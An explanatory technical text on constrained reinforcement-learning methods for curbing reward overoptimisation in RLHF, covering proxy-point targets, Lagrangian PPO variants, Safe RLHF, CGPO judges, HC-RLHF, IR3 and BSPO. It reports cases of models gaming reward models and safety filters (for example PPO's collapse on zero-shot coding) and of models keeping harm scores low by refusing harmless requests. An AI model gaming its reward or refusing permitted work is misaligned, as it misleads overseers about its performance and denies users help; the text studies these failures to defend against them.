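The team trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a set of conversations between people. The actor took up to five utterances as input and generated the next one. Two rewards compared its reply with the real one. The first was METEOR, an automatic measure of how well the words, synonyms and phrasing match. The second, the intent reward, was 1 if a classifier put both replies in the same category, such as a question or a directive, and 0 otherwise. Neither reward was a model trained on human comparisons.

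The gold measure was also automatic, averaging three scores for overlap with the real reply and three for the variety and length of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these scores so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, not to imitate human judgement. Their experiment can therefore test a remedy for overoptimisation, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

The first experiments ran PPO on each reward alone, five times each, with no KL penalty. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. The simplest way to find a reward's proxy point, the value beyond which the gold score falls, is to read it off that reward's own curve, but this works only if the two rewards are not correlated.

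Suppose the gold score depends on two rewards, x and y, as

G = 2x + 2y − x² − y²

The gold score G is highest, at 2, when both rewards, x and y, are 1. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, then G = 3x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 1.2. The gold score keeps rising after x passes 1 because the rise in y still helps more than the excess in x hurts. Training on y alone would also put the peak at 1.2, but setting both targets to 1.2 would give a gold score of only 1.92. If training on x instead lowered y by half as much, the peak would be at x = 0.4, far too early.

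Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both rewards, using data from all ten runs but ignoring regions with few measurements. The surface peaked at an intent reward of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the proxy points they had found separately. No run reached that combination, so the peak is a prediction. It stayed in the same region when they cut the number of gold measurements from 20 per run to 5. But the surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, and ten runs with 5 measurements each give only 50 data points. Many different surfaces would fit 50 points equally well, so using only 5 measurements per run looks risky.

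### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is the kind of problem described earlier for limits on harm, in which training maximises one expected reward, J₀(π), while keeping every other, Jᵢ(π), at or above a threshold dᵢ. The main reward is r₀ and the constrained ones are r₁ to r_N. The usual way to solve such a problem is through the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier μᵢ (mu) that can't be negative:

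L(π, μ) = J₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ ( Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ )

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. If a reward is 0.08 below its threshold, the bracket is −0.08, so raising its multiplier μᵢ lowers L. If the reward is above its threshold, lowering μᵢ lowers L, until μᵢ reaches zero. The lowest possible L is J₀ for a policy that meets every threshold, while L has no lower limit for a policy that misses one. The policy whose lowest possible L is highest therefore solves the constrained problem.

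The thresholds are constants, so they have no effect on the policy's gradient. What remains is the expected total of

r₀ + Σᵢ μᵢ rᵢ

This is a weighted sum of rewards, as in ordinary training, except that the weights move.

Moskovitz and colleagues learn a separate value function for each reward, calculate an advantage from each, and mix the advantages. The correct value for each reward then depends only on the actor. A single critic for the weighted sum would be harder to train, because its correct prediction would change whenever the weights changed, even if the actor stayed the same.

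### Would fixed weights do as well?

Finding the right multipliers once and keeping them fixed can fail. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the policy can stay, which earns nothing, or go right, which earns +1 in the main reward and −1 in the constrained one. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 in both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained reward must average at least 0.

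If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy goes right from there a third of the time, which gives an average main reward of 0.5 and a constrained reward of 0. The multiplier at this solution is 1, so going right earns 1 − 1 = 0 in the weighted sum, the same as staying. With the weight fixed at 1, every policy gets the same score, including one that always goes right and violates the constraint, so only a multiplier that responds to violations can rule that policy out.

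Moskovitz and colleagues cite this argument as a possible reason for their good results. But it has less force for their two best methods, which use negative KL divergence from the starting model as the main reward. If the weights are fixed and there is no discounting, the calculation for the ordinary KL penalty applies again and gives a single best policy, with probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y) exp( Σᵢ μᵢ Rᵢ(y) )

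where Rᵢ(y) is the score of response y on reward i. With one reward, this is the policy that a KL penalty with β = 1/μ aims for. The constraint does not lead to a new kind of policy. It finds the strength of penalty at which the reward reaches its target and, when there are several rewards, the balance between them. That is still useful, because the right balance would otherwise take many trial runs to find.

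### Four ways to use a target

The proxy points can serve as minimums, exact targets or maximums. The team compared four versions with ordinary PPO.

| Method | Main objective | Treatment of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | No target |
| μ-PPO | Lowest KL divergence | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Lowest KL divergence | Exactly the proxy point |
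| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | At most the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | None | Fixed-weight penalty for missing the proxy point |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO (xi-PPO) reverse the usual roles. PPO maximises the rewards and limits the divergence, while these methods set the rewards and minimise the divergence. The reasoning follows Gao and colleagues, who compared KL divergence to a resource that training spends. Without the thresholds, the best policy would be the starting model itself. Constrained RLHF often uses minimums for a different purpose. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, they are performance requirements on secondary objectives, while training maximises a primary one.

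μ-PPO only sets a minimum for each reward, so it does not stop a reward from going past its proxy point. Once the reward is above its threshold, its multiplier can fall to zero, but training on the other reward may still raise it. ξ-PPO prevents this by allowing negative multipliers, which push the reward back down.

All-PPO has an awkward objective because it maximises the same rewards that it limits. With a single reward, and leaving out the KL limit, its Lagrangian is

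J − μ( J − d ) = (1 − μ) J + μd

When the reward is below its limit, μ falls and the actor learns to raise the reward. When it is above the limit, μ rises past 1 and the actor learns to lower the reward. At the solution, μ is 1 and the reward has no weight, so the actor has no incentive to stay there. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call such problems "paradoxical". In their simplest example, a policy may take the only rewarded action at most half the time, and standard training circles the solution without reaching it.

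PPO-SAT drops the main objective and gives the actor a reward of

−Σᵢ αᵢ ( rᵢ − dᵢ )²

with fixed weights αᵢ, which have to be tuned as in ordinary PPO. The formula has another problem with a reward that is always 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, a reply with the wrong intent has a squared error of 0.23 and one with the right intent has 0.27. The penalty is therefore lowest when every reply has the wrong intent, and not when 48% have the right one. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this because it responds to the average reward.

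### One update with bounded multipliers

In practice, noise can make the multipliers swing too far. Moskovitz and colleagues limited them with the logistic function σ, as *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) had done in other reinforcement-learning tasks. The mixed advantage is

A = ( N − Σᵢ σ(μᵢ) ) A₀ + Σᵢ σ(μᵢ) Aᵢ

where A₀ is the advantage for the main objective and Aᵢ the advantage for constraint i. The number μᵢ can now take any value, because σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

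Suppose there is one constraint, the intent reward is below its target, and μ has risen to 2. The weight on the constraint is σ(2), or about 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for the main objective. A token that moves the actor away from the starting model but makes the right intent more likely might have advantages of −0.2 for the main objective and 0.5 for the constraint. The mixed advantage is

0.12 × (−0.2) + 0.88 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42

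so PPO makes the token more likely. If the reward later stays above its target until μ has fallen to −2, the weights swap. The same token would then get 0.88 × (−0.2) + 0.12 × 0.5 ≈ −0.12, and PPO would make it less likely.

For exact targets, the team replaced σ with the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that the constraint's contribution could change sign instead of only shrinking to zero. If the reward is above its target and the weight has fallen to −0.3, the main objective has a weight of 1.3. The token's mixed advantage is then 1.3 × (−0.2) − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.41, and both terms discourage the token.

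Bounded multipliers change slowly near their limits, where σ is almost flat. At a weight of 0.88, a given violation changes μ about 42% as fast as at a weight of 0.5. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, kept the weights high for too long after the actor had met a constraint. They used very little momentum.

The formula also limits how far one constraint can dominate. With two constraints, the weights add up to 2. If the actor violates only one constraint, its weight can approach 1 and the other's can approach 0, but the main reward still has a weight of about 1. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use a formula that makes all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1, so a single constraint can take nearly all the weight.

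Girgis and colleagues apply multipliers to GRPO, where a rule's influence depends on whether the program combines the scores before or after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 8 of 16 responses earn the main reward and one breaks a rule, so the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.24. If the program combines the raw scores with equal multipliers and then standardises the total, the rule has about half as much influence as the main reward. If eight responses broke the rule, the two would have equal influence. Standardising each score before combining them gives the rule equal influence in both cases.

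Neither order preserves the original Lagrangian exactly. The researchers standardise first, and acknowledge that their choice doesn't either. It gives a rare violation extra weight, which may be what a developer wants from a constraint. They report that standardising first kept the actor closer to the specified limits on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning, with task performance at least as good.

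### When critic errors move the multipliers

Updating a multiplier requires checking whether the actor currently meets the threshold. In theory, this check uses the expected reward, which a critic predicts. But Moskovitz and colleagues found that early predictions were inaccurate and moved the multipliers the wrong way, which slowed learning. They replaced the predictions with the rewards observed over the rest of each response.

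Suppose the intent reward averages 0.40 and its target is 0.48, but an untrained critic predicts 0.60. If training relies on the critic, it lowers the reward's weight because the prediction is 0.12 above the target. The weight should rise, because the observed average is 0.08 below the target. The wrong weight then affects every token in the next update.

Critic errors can cause harm more directly here than in ordinary PPO. Unlike a baseline's errors, they do not cancel on average, and a critic that is always 0.2 too high in effect lowers the threshold by 0.2. Explained variance would not reveal this error, because it ignores constant shifts. Observed rewards are noisier for a single reply, but the check needs only their average over many replies. The team still used critics to calculate the advantages, with λ at 0.95. Training the critics before the actor might also have helped, but the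 team did not test this.

### What the experiments found

Each standard run had 128,000 training steps, and the main comparison used five random seeds. To keep the comparison fair, the team chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs per method, the same number it used to find the proxy points.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The constraints mostly worked as intended. ξ-PPO came close to both targets, All-PPO stayed below them, and μ-PPO reached them but continued past the intent target, which may explain why it finished slightly behind. All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its multipliers and rewards swung widely during training, as one would expect from an objective that works against its own limits.

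The results of ξ-PPO depended on where the targets were set. With both targets 10% lower, at about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, the gold score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. The initial rise was faster because the actor met the targets early and training could then reduce the divergence. With targets 10% higher, the constraints outweighed the KL objective, and the actor pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful. The proxy points from the fitted surface also gave better results than those found for each reward separately, which supports the argument about correlated rewards.

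Training for three times as long gave more mixed results. PPO and ξ-PPO each ran for 384,000 steps with three seeds, using the settings tuned for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the standard length. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its gold score also dropped.

The sample replies illustrate how little the gold score measures. When a patient complains of a sore throat, a headache and weakness, ξ-PPO's reply asks about a fever and has the highest gold score of those shown, at 0.70. But μ-PPO's reply, which asks what is wrong with the patient's food, scores 0.67. That is higher than the 0.64 for PPO's reply, which asks what the matter is and remarks that the patient is always busy.

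### Searching for the targets during training

Finding the proxy points took ten runs before constrained training could begin. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that searches for them during a single run with the Nelder-Mead method, which uses only the scores of the points it tries, not their gradients.

With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the actor to reach each pair, and the program measures the resulting gold score. It then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs for intent and METEOR are (0.42, 0.18), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.21), and the first has the lowest gold score. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.205), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.23). Depending on the result, the search may go further in that direction, take a smaller step or shrink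 the whole triangle.

Some pairs of targets are impossible to reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent reward. The team therefore started the triangle near the untrained model's scores and spent at most an eighth of the run on any one pair. If the actor had not reached the targets by then, the program measured the gold score at whatever point the actor had reached.

The search achieved strong gold scores in 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for PPO or ξ-PPO including their preliminary runs. Sometimes it settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. In one run, the actor passed through a region with a high gold score on its way to the next targets, but the search took no measurement there. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the range of achievable targets was also small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

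They repeated the test with a third reward, BLEU, the overlap measure used in early translation work. The search again beat PPO, using one third of the total training steps. But BLEU was one of the six scores in the gold measure, so both methods were now training directly on part of the gold score. The result therefore tests whether the search can handle three rewards, but is weaker evidence about overoptimisation.

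### The gold measure is still necessary

All of these methods need some access to the gold measure, either to find the proxy points or to guide the search. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training periodically to get ratings from human evaluators or another AI system. A developer with these ratings could also use them to decide when to stop ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues list early-stopping indicators among the existing defences against overoptimisation. Constraints have an advantage when there are several rewards, because they can hold one reward steady while another continues to improve.

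A proxy point is also only as good as the measure used to find it. Gao and colleagues warn of a second kind of overoptimisation, caused by the gap between the gold labels and what people want. For example, labellers may choose answers that only appear to match their intent. A target chosen with such labels would allow training to go too far without the gold score showing it.

It is also uncertain whether these results extend to larger models and learned reward models. GPT-2 was already old and small in 2023, and METEOR and the intent reward are much simpler than a learned reward model. Neither reward can exceed 1, which protects μ-PPO and ξ-PPO from a problem that an unbounded reward could cause. If a reward is heavy-tailed, a method that minimises divergence at a given average reward would favour the policies that Kwa and colleagues warned about, which get their reward from very rare responses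 with extreme scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested the constrained method with a learned reward model, using the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

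## Can harm scores or judges' verdicts serve as constraints?

A proxy point caps a reward at the level where increasing it further stops helping. Developers also want to limit outputs that never help, such as dangerous advice or wrong answers, which requires measuring every response the actor writes. Some have trained a model to score harm, and others have used judges, which are programs or language models that pass or fail each response.

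### One score for help and another for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a model to score harm. They argue that labellers find it confusing to choose the better of two answers when the more helpful one is also more harmful. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal. Their labellers therefore marked each response as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when a single ranking covered both.

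The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harm labels:

loss = −log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l C(y_l) )

Here y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term has the same form as a reward model's loss. It depends only on the gap between two scores, so it doesn't determine the score at which harm begins. The other two terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which makes zero a meaningful threshold for the constraint.

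Ideally, every response would have a harm score of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average score instead. Safe responses can then offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses score −2 and 10% score +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. A stricter limit allows less of this offsetting, and the team lowered the limit to −3 after the first round of training.

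The actor learns by PPO from two advantages, one for the reward and one for the cost. GAE needs predictions of both, so there is a critic for each, and training involves six models instead of the usual four. The combined advantage is

A = ( A_R − μA_C ) / ( 1 + μ )

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier. A token with a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.4 gets 0.1 when μ is 1 and −0.15 when μ is 3. Updates to μ use the average of the cost model's recent scores and not the cost critic's predictions, which avoids the critic errors that misled the multipliers in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this combination PPO-Lagrangian.

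### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to get past the current model's safety training.

In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original model in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the comparisons, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. The share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

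These results are for the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed. Two other experiments give a better idea of its contribution. When the team relabelled the first round's responses with a single ranking and trained on it with ordinary PPO, helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. They also tried combining the two scores with a fixed weight, R − νC, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

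In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that with a KL penalty and a limit on average cost, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp( ( R(y) − μC(y) ) / β )

for a single fixed μ. The right weight may have been one that Dai and colleagues didn't try, perhaps between 2 and 5. A moving weight may also help because real training stops well short of the best policy. In practice, the multiplier found a better balance in one run than the team found in seven runs with fixed weights.

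### Judges that pass or fail each response

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) used Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which has neither a multiplier nor a critic, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task at once, including chat, mathematics and coding, and requests with harmful intent. Each kind of task had its own judges. Some judges were programs that compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran unit tests on code, or checked more than 30 types of precise instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others were language models that checked for false claims, unsafe content and needless refusals. A response counted as a violation if any of its judges failed it.

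In the version closest to an ordinary policy gradient, CRPG, a response that passes every judge earns

σ( r − r_base ) × max( 1 − log( π / π_ref ) / KL_max , 0 )

and any other response earns 0. The first factor compares the reward model's score, r, with its score for a baseline response to the same prompt, as PAR later did. The second lowers the reward as the response becomes more likely under the actor than under the reference model, and reaches zero at a set limit. The average reward of the batch serves as the baseline.

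Suppose the first factor is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for four responses, and the second factor is 1 for all of them. Without judges, the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. If the first response fails a unit test, its reward drops to 0 and the advantages become −0.375, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.025. The update then discourages only the first response, which the reward model scored highest.

A second version, CRRAFT, discards responses that a judge rejects or that are too far from the reference model. It then trains the actor to imitate the remaining response with the highest reward.

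Xu and colleagues compared these methods with PPO, training each for 600 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two tests of basic programming, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | HumanEval, no examples | HumanEval, four examples | MBPP, no examples | MBPP, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
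| PPO | 0.6 | 66 | 0.2 | 62 |
| CGPO with CRPG | 76 | 71 | 63 | 62 |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 70 | 68 | 57 | 58 |

When prompts contained no examples, the PPO-trained model's scores fell almost to zero, which Xu and colleagues attribute to severe reward hacking. Its scores hardly fell when prompts included examples, so the model could still program. It had probably learned to present its answers in a form that the reward model scored highly but that failed the tests.

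The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, because PPO used one reward model for every task while CGPO used several. A second experiment does isolate it, by removing all the judges from CRPG and changing nothing else. Without them, CRPG's zero-shot coding scores began to fall after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had. CRPG has no critic, so the failure didn't depend on one. The evidence is strongest for coding and mathematics, where the judges were programs that checked answers, and weaker for judges that are language models.

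### From an average to a guarantee

In Safe RLHF, the actor may satisfy the limit on the responses used in training but exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a safety margin and a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires that

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

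where K is larger when there is less data. After training, the program scores the model's responses to prompts that it had set aside, and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

bound = sample average + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on how much risk the developer accepts (about 1.28 for a 10% risk). If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

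For example, suppose the limit is 0, the sample average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 responses, the bound is −0.04, so the model passes. With 1,000, the bound is +0.02, so the model fails, although its average is the same.

Under standard statistical assumptions, the chance that the method returns a model that breaks the limit is at most the accepted risk. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an accepted risk of 10%, Chittepu and colleagues found no failures. A method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in about 4% of such experiments. Every trained model passed the final test, so the trials show that the safety margin worked but not that the test can catch a bad model.

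They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run of each method per limit. Both satisfied limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF satisfied −9 and −12. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's responses for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29. HC-RLHF used RLOO with two responses per prompt and no critic.

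The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score in training, it will do the same in the test. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model with the pairwise term alone, so a score of zero need not match the labellers' line between safe and harmful.

### A ceiling on the exploitable part of a reward

A constraint can also target reward hacking directly. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has been through RLHF and try to infer what it learned to pursue. They train a new reward model to distinguish that model's responses from those it gave before RLHF. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into simpler features, then splits each reward into contributions that sum to the total. Given about 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking,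 the method flags features that contribute unusually much to the reward in those examples, and so separates the reward into a clean part and a hacked part.

One of their remedies maximises the clean part while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average of the hacked part below a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original level. Another subtracts the hacked part with a fixed weight. The table compares them with other methods. The first two columns come from a test with a known gold reward, and the third gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

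| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2 |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8 |
| Fixed penalty on the hacked part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| Ceiling on the hacked part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8 |

The ceiling did about as well as the fixed penalty. Most of the improvement came from identifying the hacked part, since just ignoring it removed two-thirds of the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The ceiling's practical advantage is that nobody has to tune the weight. But someone must already have recognised the exploit and collected examples of it, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, so the ceiling does not cover unnoticed exploits.

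Needless refusal is a particular risk with harm scores, because a model can easily keep harm low by refusing everything. The evaluation in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a refusal as hacking if the request had a normal answer, but not if it was risky.

### When the reward finds the filter's mistakes

A cost model or a judge is a proxy too, and optimisation can exploit its mistakes. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this in a setting without training. A fixed language model writes N responses, a safety filter rejects some, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen response passes the filter but is unsafe.

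A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still fail badly here. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The program then picks an unsafe response about 63% of the time when N is 100 and 99% of the time when N is 500. The filter's average accuracy does not predict this result, because the result depends on which accepted responses get the highest rewards.

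To test this on real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and drew 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and a separate classifier to determine which responses counted as unsafe. With the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF's first round, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the responses and the filter's decisions were the same.

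The difference lay in how the two reward models ranked the safe and unsafe responses that passed the filter. At N = 256, the best unsafe response outscored the best safe one in 11.7% of selections with the Safe RLHF model and in 5.3% with Skywork. Wachi and colleagues don't explain why, but the separate labels are a plausible cause. A reward model trained to ignore harm tends to score a full answer to a dangerous question above a refusal, so it gives high scores to the responses that the filter should have stopped. The increase was modest, though, and the classifier used as ground truth also makes mistakes.

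### How far this carries over to training

The theory covers independent samples from a fixed model. Wachi and colleagues think procedures that keep adapting to the scores may amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

CGPO's CRRAFT shows how training could do so, because each update trains the actor to imitate the highest-scoring response in a small constrained best-of-N. Suppose again that 1% of the actor's responses are unsafe, pass the judges and outscore every safe one. Picking the best of 8 selects an unsafe response 7.7% of the time. If the actor copied the selected responses perfectly, an unsafe response would be selected 47% of the time in the second round and 99% in the third. Three rounds of choosing from 8 would have the same effect as choosing once from 512. The change would take longer in practice because real updates are much smaller, and longer still if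 the unsafe responses only sometimes scored highest.

A Lagrange multiplier μ would not correct the error either. In the formula for the best policy, underestimating a response's harm by one point has the same effect as adding μ points to its reward. The multiplier depends only on measured cost, so it can fall when the actor shifts towards responses whose harm the cost model underestimates.

Wang's experiments with judges as rewards showed that training can find a judge's mistakes. Using the judge as a constraint should encourage this less, because the actor gains nothing by doing more than satisfying the constraint. But the main reward still favours the highest-scoring accepted responses, including any that the judge accepted by mistake.

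The evidence from constrained training is mixed. In CGPO, the safety judge was Llama Guard 2, and a separately trained classifier measured the results. In the CRPG version, the measured rate of safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. The actor may have learned to get past the judge, but a simpler explanation is that it refused less often overall. It refused 4% of harmless requests, down from 16%, and a model that refuses less will probably also answer more requests that it should refuse. The version of CGPO with the lowest violation rate, 1%, refused 24% of harmless requests.

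In Safe RLHF, people judged only 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful, so the actor can't have exploited the cost model on a large scale, at least on the test prompts. The new labels in each round probably helped, because the next cost model could learn from the last one's mistakes. A long training run against a single cost model would be a harder test.

Keeping the actor close to the reference model limits the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those from the reference model that pass the filter. Wachi and colleagues prove that for any policy that writes only accepted responses, however it was obtained, the unsafe share is at most

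κ + √( χ² κ(1 − κ) )

where χ² (chi-squared) measures the policy's distance from the filtered reference model and penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. If κ is 1% and χ² is 1, the unsafe share can't exceed about 11%.

The KL limits used in RLHF can be too loose to give such protection. If 1% of the reference model's responses are unsafe but pass the filter, an actor could produce only such responses at a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, which a limit of 10 would allow.

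## Can a critic keep the policy where the reward model is reliable?

A KL limit restricts movement away from the reference model equally in every direction, but a reward model tends to make more mistakes on responses unlike those in its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured this difference during ordinary PPO training. It split the actor's responses by whether they contained any token that would be extremely unlikely at that point in the reward model's training data. It then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy reward model and a larger gold model preferred the same one.

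The proxy was right 75.9% of the time for responses without unlikely tokens and 58.1% of the time for responses with them, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was 17.8 points in this run and 15.8 and 9.3 points in two repeats. Responses with unlikely tokens became more common during training, so the actor was increasingly trained on scores that were little better than guesses. Later in training, the actor had also had more time to learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

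### Estimating what the data supports

The paper's method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), is meant to keep the actor within the reward model's training data by changing what the critic learns. It first identifies which tokens the data supports. A token aₜ is supported after text sₜ if π_D(aₜ | sₜ), the probability that a response in the data continues with aₜ after sₜ, is above zero.

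Counting examples would not work, because almost every half-written response is unique. BSPO therefore trains a language model to estimate the probabilities. A reward model usually starts as a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a score. BSPO keeps both layers, and trains the combined model, ScoreLM, with

loss = preference loss − 0.01 × average of log π_D(aₜ | sₜ)

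The second term is ordinary next-token training on the preference data. ScoreLM ranked responses about as accurately as a standard reward model, and it adds little memory or computation because one model does both jobs. Since a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, BSPO treats tokens with a probability below 0.0001 as unsupported.

### Changing the critic's target

BSPO then trains the critic towards

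- rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the usual one-step target, if the token that led to state sₜ was supported
- −15 if that token was unsupported

The value −15 is meant to be lower than that of any supported response. The critic therefore predicts a very low value for an unsupported token, whatever score the reward model would give the finished response. It also learns to predict lower values for earlier text if the actor is likely to choose an unsupported token next.

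Suppose the critic predicts 2 before an unsupported token and −15 after it. With no discounting, the token's residual is −17. If the next token is supported and the prediction returns to 2, that token's residual is +17. GAE combines the two, so the unsupported token's advantage is

−17 + 17λ

This is −17 when λ is 0, −0.85 when λ is 0.95, and zero when λ is 1. The penalty reaches the actor only through bootstrapping, so setting the actor's λ to 1, as EasyPPO does, would remove its effect on the actor. These values are only rough, because a neural critic's predictions may stay low for several tokens, which would make the penalty stronger.

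### What the guarantee covers

The BSPO paper proves that an actor that always moves to the highest-valued token will use only supported tokens. Its expected reward then rises in every round until the actor reaches the best policy limited to supported tokens. For any policy limited in this way, the changed critic gives supported tokens the same values as the unchanged critic would.

The proof assumes exact values for every token in every state, exact knowledge of which tokens the data supports, and a discount factor below 1. Real training uses a learned critic, an estimated π_D and small PPO steps. The theorem also concerns the reward used in training, which in RLHF is the proxy. It therefore guarantees that the actor will find the supported policy with the highest proxy reward, but the proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of comparisons involving supported responses.

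BSPO also checks support one token at a time. Even if every token is plausible, the whole response can be unlike anything in the data, for example because it is far too long.

### How this differs from a KL penalty

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the actor raises it to 50%. A KL penalty penalises the increase even if the token is common in the reward model's training data, while BSPO does not penalise it in that case. If a token instead has a probability of 1% under the reference model but 0.005% in the reward data, an actor that leaves it at 1% incurs no KL penalty for it, but BSPO's critic gives it the lowest possible value.

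The two boundaries can differ a lot because the preference data often comes from models other than the reference model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that when the reference model did not write the reward model's training examples, a KL penalty does not address the problem of the actor's responses being unfamiliar to the reward model. They add that an actor should move away from the reference model when there is good reason to expect an improvement. The two methods can be combined, as in BSPO's published algorithm, which keeps a KL penalty in the reward.

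### Testing BSPO with a gold reward

The main BSPO experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels, and used each to train Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO to PPO (with and without a KL penalty), constrained PPO, and two methods that combined four reward models.

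With BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards rose together at all three proxy sizes, and the final gold reward was the highest of any method. Most of the other methods overoptimised, and unsupported tokens became much more common as they did. These tokens stayed rare under BSPO. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where PPO with a KL penalty had already begun to fail.

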